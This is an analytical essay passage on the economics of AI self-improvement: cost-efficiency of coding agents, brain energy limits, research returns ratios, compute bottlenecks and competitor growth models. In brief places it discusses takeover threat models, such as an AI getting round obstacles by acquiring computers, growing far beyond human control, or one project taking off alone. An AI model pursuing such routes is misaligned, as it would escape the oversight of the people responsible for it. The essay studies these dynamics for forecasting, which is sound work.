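A cheaper combination calls the strong model only when the cheap one fails. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compared four set-ups on 300 coding tasks. The cheapest passed 65.7% at $0.10 per task, and the best passed 76.7% at $0.52. Using the best one for everything costs $3.80 for each additional task passed, although its average cost per pass is $0.68. If a solved task is worth $1, the best set-up makes a profit, but the cheapest makes more than twice as much. An owner who tried the cheapest set-up first and sent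 only its failures to the best one would pass at least as many tasks as with the best set-up alone. This would cost about $0.28 per task, if the failures cost the best set-up no more than its average task.

So the copying argument is right that nobody should use B for work that copies of A can do, but wrong that nobody should build B, because B may be the only way to do the rest. Users already divide work this way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) used some of the most capable models available for research and GPT-5.6 Luna for housekeeping, such as adding papers to a collection.

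### Whether people are cheaper

Yudkowsky describes, but does not endorse, a scenario he calls the "intelligence fizzle", in which smarter AIs are possible but not worth their cost. In this scenario, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that puts w units of mental work into improving itself gains log(w), and if it reinvests that gain, it gets log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000, using natural logarithms, reinvesting raises the result from 6.908 to 6.915, and another round adds less than 0.00001.

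In this scenario, engineers build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It achieves much less than he did, because the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of such AIs achieve only slightly more than one. Companies then find it cheaper to employ people. Even Intel has little reason to build new factories, since faster chips aren't much more useful than the old ones.

The logarithm supports this case less than it seems to. It explains why the millionth artificial von Neumann adds almost nothing, but a millionth human genius would add almost nothing either. It doesn't explain why the first AI should cost more than a person, which requires a separate argument about costs.

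The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium, that the only way to get very human-like thought at a useful speed is to run it on something very like human tissue. In theory, any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, including whatever a brain does, but the theory assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. In his view, the closer the tissue is to a real brain, the more cost-efficient it becomes "to just make a human".

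Nine months is an odd figure for Kelly to choose, because a newborn can't work. Raising and training an adult takes about twenty years, while trained software can be copied. His argument also covers only minds that think as people do. He expects AIs to be useful because they think differently, so he isn't predicting that AI in general will cost too much.

He adds that no design can be best at everything, so a general mind will lose to specialists at each particular job. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed this into a broader case against superintelligence, and the blogger Kaura answered both in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepts that trade-offs exist but thinks many of the known ones come from biology. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy a person gets from food. Its neurons would misfire at random if they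 were much smaller, and its signals travel slowly. Evolution also shaped it for getting on with other people, sometimes in ways that make its reasoning worse. When several people work on a problem, each puts great effort into learning much the same things, and they then have to exchange what they know through vague language.

A machine needn't have any of these limits. Kaura concedes that people may always be more efficient at human-style reasoning, but an AI can do a task in another way, and faster hardware may make up for its inefficiency. This is a good reply to the view that human ability is close to a natural maximum. It is weaker on price, because escaping the brain's limits doesn't show what the alternative will cost.

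In some kinds of work, AI is already cheap. The best coding set-up cost $0.52 per task, which a person on $15 an hour earns in about two minutes. This doesn't rule out the fizzle for harder work, but it shows that AIs can undercut people without matching the brain's design.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a reason why people might keep some jobs even if AIs could do all of them. In its model, wages end up at the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Suppose a machine could replace a receptionist for $2 an hour in electricity but could earn $30 an hour designing drugs. Employing a receptionist at $25 then makes sense, because it frees the machine for the more valuable work. People are also cheaper in the fizzle, but for the opposite reason, which is that extra computing power accomplishes too little to be worth buying.

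### The electricity bill

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, uses physics to estimate how close the brain is to the limit of energy efficiency. He starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. Bits need more energy than this if they have to be reliable or travel along a wire. From the length of the brain's wiring and the number of its connections, he estimates that its signals and calculations need between a few tenths of a watt and two watts. He thinks the brain uses about 10 watts, which would put it within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. If so, engineers who match the brain will already have made most of the improvements that physics allows, leaving little room for a rapid takeoff.

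Chips compare badly with the brain. Cannell estimates that a single graphics chip (GPU) from 2021 could do about as many operations per second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. One brain-sized network would therefore need about 1,000 chips to hold it, and those chips could run 1,000 copies of it at once. He estimates that each copy would need about 1 kilowatt of power. In the discussion that followed, he wrote that an AI has to outcompete people to be economically viable, so it can't be 10,000 times less energy-efficient than they are.

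Other readers disputed the physics. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects Cannell's energy analysis, and a prize contest on his claims drew over a hundred comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners, whom the organiser chose for their technical arguments, not their views on takeoff. The same post cites Joe Carlsmith's point that the most efficient way to do a task "need not resemble the brain's". So even if the brain were perfectly efficient, that would not show how much energy a different kind of mind needs.

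The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, also pointed out that electricity is cheap, an answer that works even if Cannell is right about the brain. A brain uses about 20 watts. A machine that needs 1,000 times as much uses 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is well below the minimum wage in Massachusetts, where Byrnes lives.

Byrnes had originally written 10,000 times, remembering the brain's power as 12 watts. At the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour he assumed, that gives $12 an hour, just under the state's minimum wage of $14.25 at the time. Another reader pointed out that 20 watts gives $20 an hour, above the minimum wage, and Byrnes changed his figure to 1,000. The reader added that a data centre had recently quoted about 40 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table gives the hourly cost at 10 cents, 40 cents and 15 cents, which many American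 businesses pay in 2026.

| Power compared with a brain | Kilowatts | Hourly cost at 10 cents per kWh | At 15 cents | At 40 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 0.02 | $0.002 | $0.003 | $0.008 |
| 50 times (Cannell's estimate) | 1 | $0.10 | $0.15 | $0.40 |
| 1,000 times | 20 | $2 | $3 | $8 |
| 10,000 times | 200 | $20 | $30 | $80 |

The minimum wage in Massachusetts is now $15, so Byrnes's corrected claim still holds at all three prices. If the machine uses 10,000 times the brain's power, it costs more than low-paid workers, as Cannell says. But it could still replace a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, so whether it is "economically viable" depends on the job.

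Cannell replied that electricity is only part of the cost. He estimated that renting the chips would cost about $20,000 a year per agent, including about $2,000 for power and cooling. That is about $2.28 an hour if the agent works around the clock. He thought this would give it little or no advantage over low-paid manual workers and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers and researchers. He added that if such an AI existed, chip prices would rise sharply until factories could make more chips.

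This reply undermines his emphasis on energy. By his figures, a chip that used half as much power would save $1,000 a year, while software that needed half as many chips would save $10,000. Byrnes had similarly written that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity for them, and Cannell agreed that chip production was by far the bigger bottleneck at the time.

Prices in 2026 fit this picture. Even if the whole $0.52 price of a coding task went on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would run Byrnes's 20-kilowatt machine for only 16 minutes, and the price also has to cover chips. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, written in September 2026, reports that the price of the most capable model has risen along with its capability, but that the work bought that month should soon cost much less. Buyers are paying extra for the best model available, and the cost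 of power explains little of that premium.

Cannell's point about the world's power supply is stronger. By his figures, the world produces less than 5 terawatts, which would run at most 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. At 1 kilowatt it would run 5 billion, and at a brain's 20 watts, 250 billion. So energy efficiency may hardly affect whether the first such AI makes money, but it could limit how many can run. Cannell said energy was not an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI but would be one on a superintelligence. His critics replied that an AI could be far beyond human control well before it reached that limit.

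He also said that energy efficiency is extremely important for robots, because they have to carry their power supply. A 2-kilowatt-hour battery would run a 20-kilowatt computer for six minutes. Byrnes suggested in the same discussion that artificial brains could stay indoors and control distant robot bodies by radio. That would solve the problem in a warehouse, but not for a robot that has to react instantly or work out of radio range.

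### Which resource has to be efficient

Efficiency matters in whichever resource is scarce and expensive, and that is often not the easiest one to measure. Cannell estimated that the chips Nvidia made in 2021 matched about 5 million brains in operations per second. Byrnes noted that if memory was the constraint, the figure would be closer to 5,000. Another participant pointed out that the staff of SpaceX use about as many calories as the same number of ninth-graders, so calorie use is a poor guide to which group can build a rocket.

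Sometimes the scarce resource is human attention. Within a day of starting one run, the agents in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* had written more notes than the researchers could read in a week. People's time is expensive, and cheap models can use a lot of it because someone has to check their wrong answers too. The table shows the cost of a correct answer on *SWE Atlas*, assuming that a person checks every answer.

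| Model | Pass rate | Cost per task | Cost per correct answer if checks are free | If each check costs $1 | If each check costs $10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | $0.35 | $2.33 | $9.00 | $69.00 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 35% | $1.15 | $3.29 | $6.14 | $31.86 |
| GPT 5.4 | 40% | $1.90 | $4.75 | $7.25 | $29.75 |

When checks are free, Gemini 3 Flash is the most efficient of the three and GPT 5.4 the least. Gemini loses its lead once a check costs more than 25 cents, which pays for one minute of work at $15 an hour. If a check costs more than $4.10, GPT 5.4 is the cheapest way to get a correct answer.

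## The case that returns must pass a threshold, not only stay positive

A customer who buys correct answers needs each one to be worth more than it costs. A developer who uses AI to improve AI can make improvements that are all worth more than they cost and still see progress slow down, because each improvement may take more work than the one before. Progress speeds up only if each improvement adds enough research ability to finish the next one in less time despite the extra work, which is a stricter condition than positive returns.

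### Neutrons and designers

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. If k is 0.5, then 1,000 neutrons lead to 500, then 250, then 125, and the chain adds about 1,000 neutrons in all before it dies out. If k is 0.9, the chain adds about 9,000 and still dies out. Returns are positive in both cases, but the chain can grow only if k is above 1.

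Fermi's team raised k by slowly pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons. After each pull the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. On the last pull k reached 1.0006, and the number doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

Yudkowsky doesn't present the reactor as evidence about AI. Bricks can't rearrange themselves to get round a rod, whereas an AI may look for ways past an obstacle, such as buying more computers. He uses k to sort opinions about what happens when AIs improve AIs. A value well below 1 is the "intelligence fizzle" from the previous section. A value slightly above 1 describes the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. He attributes to Hanson the view that AI would gradually speed up this growth until the economy took between a month and a year to double. A value far above 1 would be an explosion, in which an AI improves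 its own software or gets hold of existing computers, so it needn't wait for new chip factories.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls a similar requirement the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves, that AI can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence by more than 100. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail, with a 10% gain leading to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation would still improve on the last, but the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

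He needs the thesis to hold for only one type of AI, and only until it reaches superintelligence. He also admits that the argument, like Naam's figures, depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. One way to avoid this problem is to replace intelligence with a specific ability that amplifies itself. Better programmers, for example, may be able to write programs that are better at programming.

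Thorstad objects, in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, that Chalmers gives the thesis only brief support. He points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Computers have not become 33 million times as intelligent. This is a good argument against the view that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. But Chalmers's thesis concerns how much better a more intelligent designer's designs are, and the number of transistors is weak evidence of that. It is also unclear what "33 million times as intelligent" would mean.

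### The research equation

Recent work mostly avoids this problem by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence. It uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

Ȧ = δR^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the amount of research an AI can do with a unit of computing power. Ȧ is how fast A is rising. R is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

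The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working in parallel make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above zero, describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, doubling A halves its growth rate. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy improvements that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size with the amount of data.

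With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate therefore keeps falling. It may not fall if AIs do the research, because a more efficient AI can do more of it on the same computers. Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, C. Their research effort is C times A. Putting this in place of R and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

The *returns ratio* is λ divided by β. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows down. If it equals 1, A grows at a constant rate.

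The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (This is exact when λ is 1. Otherwise it holds when research effort grows at a steady rate.) If the ratio is 0.5, doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. But the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so AIs that work only 1.41 times as fast need 1.41 times as long to complete it. They would have to work twice as fast to complete it in the same time.

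The table shows how long each doubling of cumulative research takes if the first takes a year. It assumes that researchers don't duplicate each other's work and that a new AI starts work only at the end of each round.

| Returns ratio | Efficiency gain per round | Second round | Fifth round | Tenth round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 17 months | 4 years | 23 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
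| 1.07 | 2.1 times | 11.4 months | 9.9 months | 7.8 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 6 months | 23 days | 17 hours |

In the top row, every round makes the AI 41% more efficient, so after ten rounds it is 32 times as efficient as when it started. But the ten rounds take 75 years. With a ratio of 1, ten rounds take ten years and make the AI 1,024 times as efficient.

Research can be profitable even when progress is slowing. A company that spends $100 million a year running its AIs could do the same work for $71 million after a 41% gain in efficiency. If the research costs $20 million, it pays for itself within a year. Crawlviati's condition is met here even though the returns ratio is only 0.5, so the threshold determines whether progress accelerates, not whether research is worth buying.

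Some authors use r for the returns ratio, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the exponent in the combined equation, Ȧ = kA^r, where r equals 1 + λ − β. Ord's r and the returns ratio cross 1 at the same point but usually differ elsewhere. If λ is 1 and β is 2, the returns ratio is 0.5 while Ord's r is 0, which means that efficiency rises by the same amount every year. Ord's r equals 1 + β × (returns ratio − 1).

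### Why capability and efficiency each need to pass

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) apply the returns ratio to a future in which AIs do all AI research. The explosion in their title is an acceleration that comes from better software alone. Tadepalli wanted a test that works while people still do some of the research.

His model therefore has two returns ratios. One is for efficiency, the output that AIs get from each unit of computing power on the tasks they can do. The other is for capability, the share of research tasks that AIs can do at all. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The ratios are:

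- Efficiency returns: λη/β
- Capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β)

As before, σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. Progress keeps accelerating only if both ratios are above 1, and the smaller one determines the long-run pace.

Greater efficiency alone can't keep progress accelerating, because the AIs end up waiting for people to do their tasks. This limits research output to the ceiling described in the previous section. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research has to more than double that ceiling, which requires AIs that can do more kinds of tasks.

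Greater capability alone isn't enough to sustain progress, because every newly automated task has to share the same computers. Teaching the AIs new tasks spreads their labour over more of the research without increasing the total amount of labour. Progress slows as ideas keep getting harder to find. Tadepalli compares efficiency improvements to population growth because they, unlike new capabilities, add automated researchers.

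Tadepalli's definitions differ from everyday usage. If a new AI writes much better code for the same price, most people would call it more capable. Tadepalli counts this as a gain in efficiency, because the old AI could already write code. So if efficiency is the bottleneck, as he finds likely, making AIs better at tasks they already do would help in the same way as making them cheaper.

### Estimating the two ratios

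To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. He estimates that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the required doubling.

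Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, and he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do. This gives capability returns of 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share of tasks by a factor of 2.5, which raises the ceiling on research output about 11-fold.

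The 60% figure has a weak basis. It comes from the distribution of METR's task lengths above four hours, and only 15 tasks with measured times are that long. The longest takes 18.5 hours, while many research projects take months. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the figure to about 30%, which would reduce capability returns to about 1.4.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values.

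| | Best guess | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

(The median for capability is below the best guess because two of the ranges, for task lengths and for σ, are centred on lower values than his best guesses.)

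Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only capability passes the threshold, in 7% only efficiency does, and in 7% neither does. The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Someone who chose different ranges would get a different share from the same evidence. He writes that even if the model is exactly right, the data are too noisy to support a precise probability, and that they describe past AI development, not the present.

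The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. When Tadepalli sorts the simulations by that rate, none of those in the slowest fifth accelerate, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. His rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, which would give very different answers on their own:

| What the estimate measures | Growth rate per year | Efficiency returns if used alone |
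| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices for running open models at a fixed test score, adjusted for better hardware | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Improvements in training that help models of any size | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The last row comes from researchers who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the model contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed only a factor of 2.6. This is a serious problem for extrapolating past progress to a world with fixed hardware, because much of that progress may have required ever larger computers. Tadepalli gives this estimate a weight of only one sixth. He gives half the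 weight to the top row because it is the only one that measures the cost of running AIs rather than training them, although it covers few models and a short period.

The estimate also depends on how one counts research effort. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, which would put efficiency returns above 4. If research effort includes computing power for experiments, its growth rate rises to 1.15 and efficiency returns fall to 0.8. It isn't clear which count is right, since companies also learn from research done elsewhere.

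### Other estimates

Tadepalli compares his estimate of efficiency returns with five earlier ones. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses progress in computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives separate estimates for language models and computer vision. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also starts with computer vision but adjusts the result heavily.

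| Source | Central estimate | Range | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the cost of running AI models |
| Eth and Davidson | None | 1–4 | Several areas of AI software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
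| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values on both sides of it. The estimates also share many of the same weaknesses, so agreement between them is less reassuring than it looks. Davidson and Houlden set out theirs step by step, which shows how much judgement can go into such a number:

| Step | Returns ratio so far |
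| --- | --- |
| Start with an estimate for computer vision from the research group Epoch AI | 1.4 |
| Double it, because more efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Raise it for improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts | 4 |
| Lower it because computing power for experiments will stop growing | 3 |
| Lower it because researchers will no longer get bigger computers to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
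| Lower it because improvements will be harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The second step is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the calculation gives about 0.6, and progress slows instead of accelerating. The step also treats a more capable AI as equivalent to some number of extra copies, the assumption Tadepalli's model was meant to avoid.

Ho and Whitfill have doubts about the whole approach. They find some evidence for a ratio above 1 but think the data are weak and the models badly specified, and they call for experiments that measure the returns directly. One reader replied that it would be more useful to study what stops AIs from doing the research tasks. For instance, AIs might learn too slowly from small amounts of data or have too few examples of people doing the work. Studying this would tell us more about capability, but we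 would still need to know how quickly efficiency improves.

### Computers for experiments

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power needed to run AI researchers. Real AI research also needs computing power to train new models and test ideas. A company with a million automated researchers and no spare chips might have to leave most of their ideas untested.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means the two have to be combined in fixed proportions, as with cars and drivers. An elasticity above 1 means plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

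Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and Tadepalli reports two of their results. When they counted all the computing power that companies use for research, the elasticity was 2.58, so abundant AI labour could largely make up for scarce computing power. When they counted only experiments as large as the biggest current models, it was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. In that case a fixed stock of computers would stop the acceleration even if both of Tadepalli's ratios were well above 1. Which estimate is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

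Davidson and Houlden choose a value in between, an elasticity of exactly 1. With fixed hardware and equal weight on labour and experiments, quadrupling the labour only doubles the effective research input. This halves the returns ratio. Their central assumptions, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.25, give a ratio of 1.2, compared with 2.4 if experiments needed no computers.

Tadepalli leaves out two other things that could speed up progress. If an AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, this would count in his model only as a gain in efficiency on that one task. In his model, people also always do some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research.

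### Progress can be fast without accelerating

Automation can make progress much faster from the start, whatever the returns ratio. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AIs, each of which thinks 30 times as fast. Using surveys of researchers and simple economic models, they estimate that this would speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. At the median, software efficiency, which they assume has recently doubled every three months, would double in about 11 days.

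After that, each doubling in the model takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where r is the returns ratio and p is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of AI labour doubles. With the model's central values of 1.2 for r and 0.3 for p, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, so progress accelerates gently.

Now suppose the ratio is only 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 5% longer than the last. Twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement, would take about 13 months, compared with five years at the old pace. Progress would be slowing down the whole time and would still be far faster than people are used to. (This assumes that software is nowhere near its limits and that the ratio stays at 0.8.)

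The ratio may also not stay above 1. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching a limit, and they assume that the ratio falls steadily to zero along the way. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. They think there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten.

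### How long each round takes

The research equation treats progress as continuous, as if every improvement immediately helped to find the next. Ord points out that an AI company works in cycles, designing a new model, training it, testing it and then using it to help develop the next one. He calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*.

Fermi's reactor shows how much a threshold can matter. The reaction took two minutes to double because it could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

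In the continuous equation, a constant returns ratio above 1 makes efficiency infinite at a definite date. This is the usual picture of an explosion, though hardly anyone expects it to happen. Ord shows that it can't happen unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each round takes at least a month, a company completes only finitely many rounds by any given date, and each adds only a finite amount.

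Even if each round is shorter than the last, infinitely many rounds may not fit into a finite time. As with the shrinking gains discussed earlier, it depends on how fast the rounds shorten. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on add up to an infinite time, but if the first takes a year and each takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. Ord then needs only one more condition, that the gains add up to an unlimited total, even if they shrink.

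Suppose the returns ratio is 2, as in the last row of the first table, but training a new model always takes at least a month. The first four rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later round takes a month. If each round still makes the AI four times as efficient, growth settles into a steady exponential. If the AI uses the waiting time to find bigger improvements, growth can keep accelerating, but efficiency is still finite on every date. Quadrupling every month would still be very fast, so a minimum training time doesn't make the process safe or slow.

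Ord also warns against drawing firm conclusions from a ratio measured over a few years. A ratio above 1 is some evidence that progress will accelerate, but later progress depends on parts of the curve that nobody has observed. This would be true even if the measurements were perfect, and the ones in the tables above are far from perfect.

Ord also argues that models of this kind mostly describe growing efficiency, not growing intelligence. In the simplest version, AIs get cheaper to run, so a company can run more of them, but no individual AI becomes cleverer. Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a better name for this. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also use their research to become more intelligent. But even unlimited computing power might not let today's kinds of AI do well at everything. Much of their recent progress has come from training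 on problems whose answers a computer can check, and progress may stall where no such check exists.

### More efficient than its own past self

All these thresholds assume fixed hardware. Tadepalli makes this assumption because software progress might accelerate too quickly for new chips to matter much. Over longer periods hardware grows, which makes the thresholds much easier to meet. The computing power used to train leading models has risen about 4.5-fold a year.

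Suppose the returns ratio is 0.5 and the number of computers doubles every year. If AI also becomes twice as efficient each year, the amount of research quadruples, which is two doublings. At a ratio of 0.5, two doublings of research bring one doubling of efficiency, so efficiency can keep doubling every year. With fixed hardware, its growth would keep slowing down.

If earnings from AI pay for the new computers, the threshold falls. Suppose that every doubling of efficiency lets the owner afford twice as many computers. The amount of AI research then quadruples each time, and a ratio above 0.5 is enough for acceleration. This resembles the growing budget that removed the ceiling from Naam's example. Crawlviati's condition also becomes relevant again, because an owner who loses money on each improvement can't keep buying computers. But a chip factory takes years to build, and prices may rise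 as everyone tries to buy, so the earnings may not turn into hardware quickly enough.

An AI can meet all of these conditions while remaining less efficient than its rivals. With fixed hardware, it has to become more efficient than its own past self, and quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Suppose that A and B from the first section are now used for research. A gets 10 units of research from each unit of resource, with a returns ratio of 0.8, while B gets 3, with a ratio of 1.2. After three doublings of cumulative research, A gets 53 and B gets 36. B is still less efficient, but its progress is speeding up while A's is slowing down. If the ratios held, B would overtake A during the fifth doubling. B would probably also reach that point before A does, because it started with 100 times as much hardware.

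## When a less efficient competitor outgrows a more efficient one

An AI can improve faster than it used to and still fall behind a rival that improves even faster. For this reason, the blogger Ben Hoffman argues that a self-improving AI would leave every competitor behind only if working on itself is the fastest way for an AI to improve. If an AI could improve faster by selling its work and buying what it needs, AIs that trade would outpace one that works only on itself.

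In his model, an AI's intelligence depends on its hardware, which it can buy, and its software, which it has to write for itself. Increasing only one of them brings diminishing returns, as in the simple formula I = √(H × S), where I is intelligence, H is hardware and S is software. Suppose two AIs start with one unit of each, and one unit of intelligence can write one unit of software in a year or earn enough to buy one unit of hardware. A "hermit" spends all its time writing its own software, and a "trader" divides its time equally between writing software and earning money for hardware.

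Both start out growing at 50% a year. The hermit has positive returns the whole time, but its hardware never changes, so its intelligence grows linearly and reaches 6 after ten years. The trader's grows exponentially and reaches 148.

If computers cost four times as much, the trader's long-run growth rate halves, but its growth is still exponential. Hoffman finds that the best way to divide the time doesn't depend on the price of hardware. The result does depend on the formula, however. If doubling the software doubled intelligence on the same computers, the hermit would grow exponentially too. Anyone who expects one secretive project to take off by itself has to believe something like this.

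In a 2008 post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson tests the same expectation on an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which makes tools that improve one another. It sells a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to continue until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

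The nearest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, whose team used its own computer tools to build better ones. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and the team broke up. Hanson doesn't think Engelbart lacked key ideas, but good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. So even if each of Engelbart's tools helped his team make the next one, the industry outside could improve its tools faster.

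One failed team is weak evidence about AI. Yudkowsky replied that human brains, unlike the team, did take over the world. He attributed the difference largely to "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and saw no reason why AIs would gain more from past successes than human teams of toolmakers do.

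### Return times reinvestment

How fast a competitor grows depends on two numbers:

growth rate = net return per unit of resource per year × fraction of that return reinvested

Suppose A earns a net return of 20% a year on its resources and B earns 12%, and these rates don't change as A and B grow. A is more efficient, but its owner reinvests only a quarter of the return, so A grows at 5% a year. B's owner reinvests everything, so B grows at 12%.

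If A starts ten times as large, B catches up in about 33 years, which is the natural logarithm of 10 divided by the difference in growth rates (2.30/0.07). If both reinvest only at the end of each year, it takes 36 years. The table shows how the catch-up time changes with the fraction that A's owner reinvests.

| Fraction A reinvests | A's growth rate | Years until B overtakes | B's share of the total after 50 years |
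| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 19 | 98% |
| 25% | 5% | 33 | 77% |
| 50% | 10% | 115 | 21% |
| 60% | 12% | Never | 9% |
| 100% | 20% | Never | 0.2% |

B grows about 400-fold over the 50 years in every row, and the rows differ only in how much A's owner reinvests. In the last row, B's share falls from 9% to 0.2%. Crawlviati could still call every row a success, since B always has positive returns and never stops growing.

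In the second row, B therefore outgrows A only because A's owner reinvests less than 60%. Company owners often have reasons to take money out. Bacteria have no owners to do this, so a wasteful microbe needs some other advantage to outgrow an efficient one.

### Other ways for B to win

A company can also invest more than it earns. Suppose B borrows two units for each one it owns, at 5% interest. It earns 12% on its own unit and keeps 7% on each borrowed one, so it grows by 26% a year. That beats A's 20% as long as A doesn't borrow. But if B's return fell to 3%, it would lose 2% on each borrowed unit and shrink by 1% a year, whereas without the loans it would grow by 3%.

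In Hoffman's model, borrowed money can buy hardware but not the improvements an AI makes to its own software. Once the loans are large enough, the AI should spend all its own time on software, and further borrowing only buys more hardware.

B may also use its resources more often. If A earns 20% on a project that takes a year, and B earns 4% on one that takes a month, A's return per project is five times B's. But B can reinvest twelve times a year and grow by 60%, while A grows by 20%.

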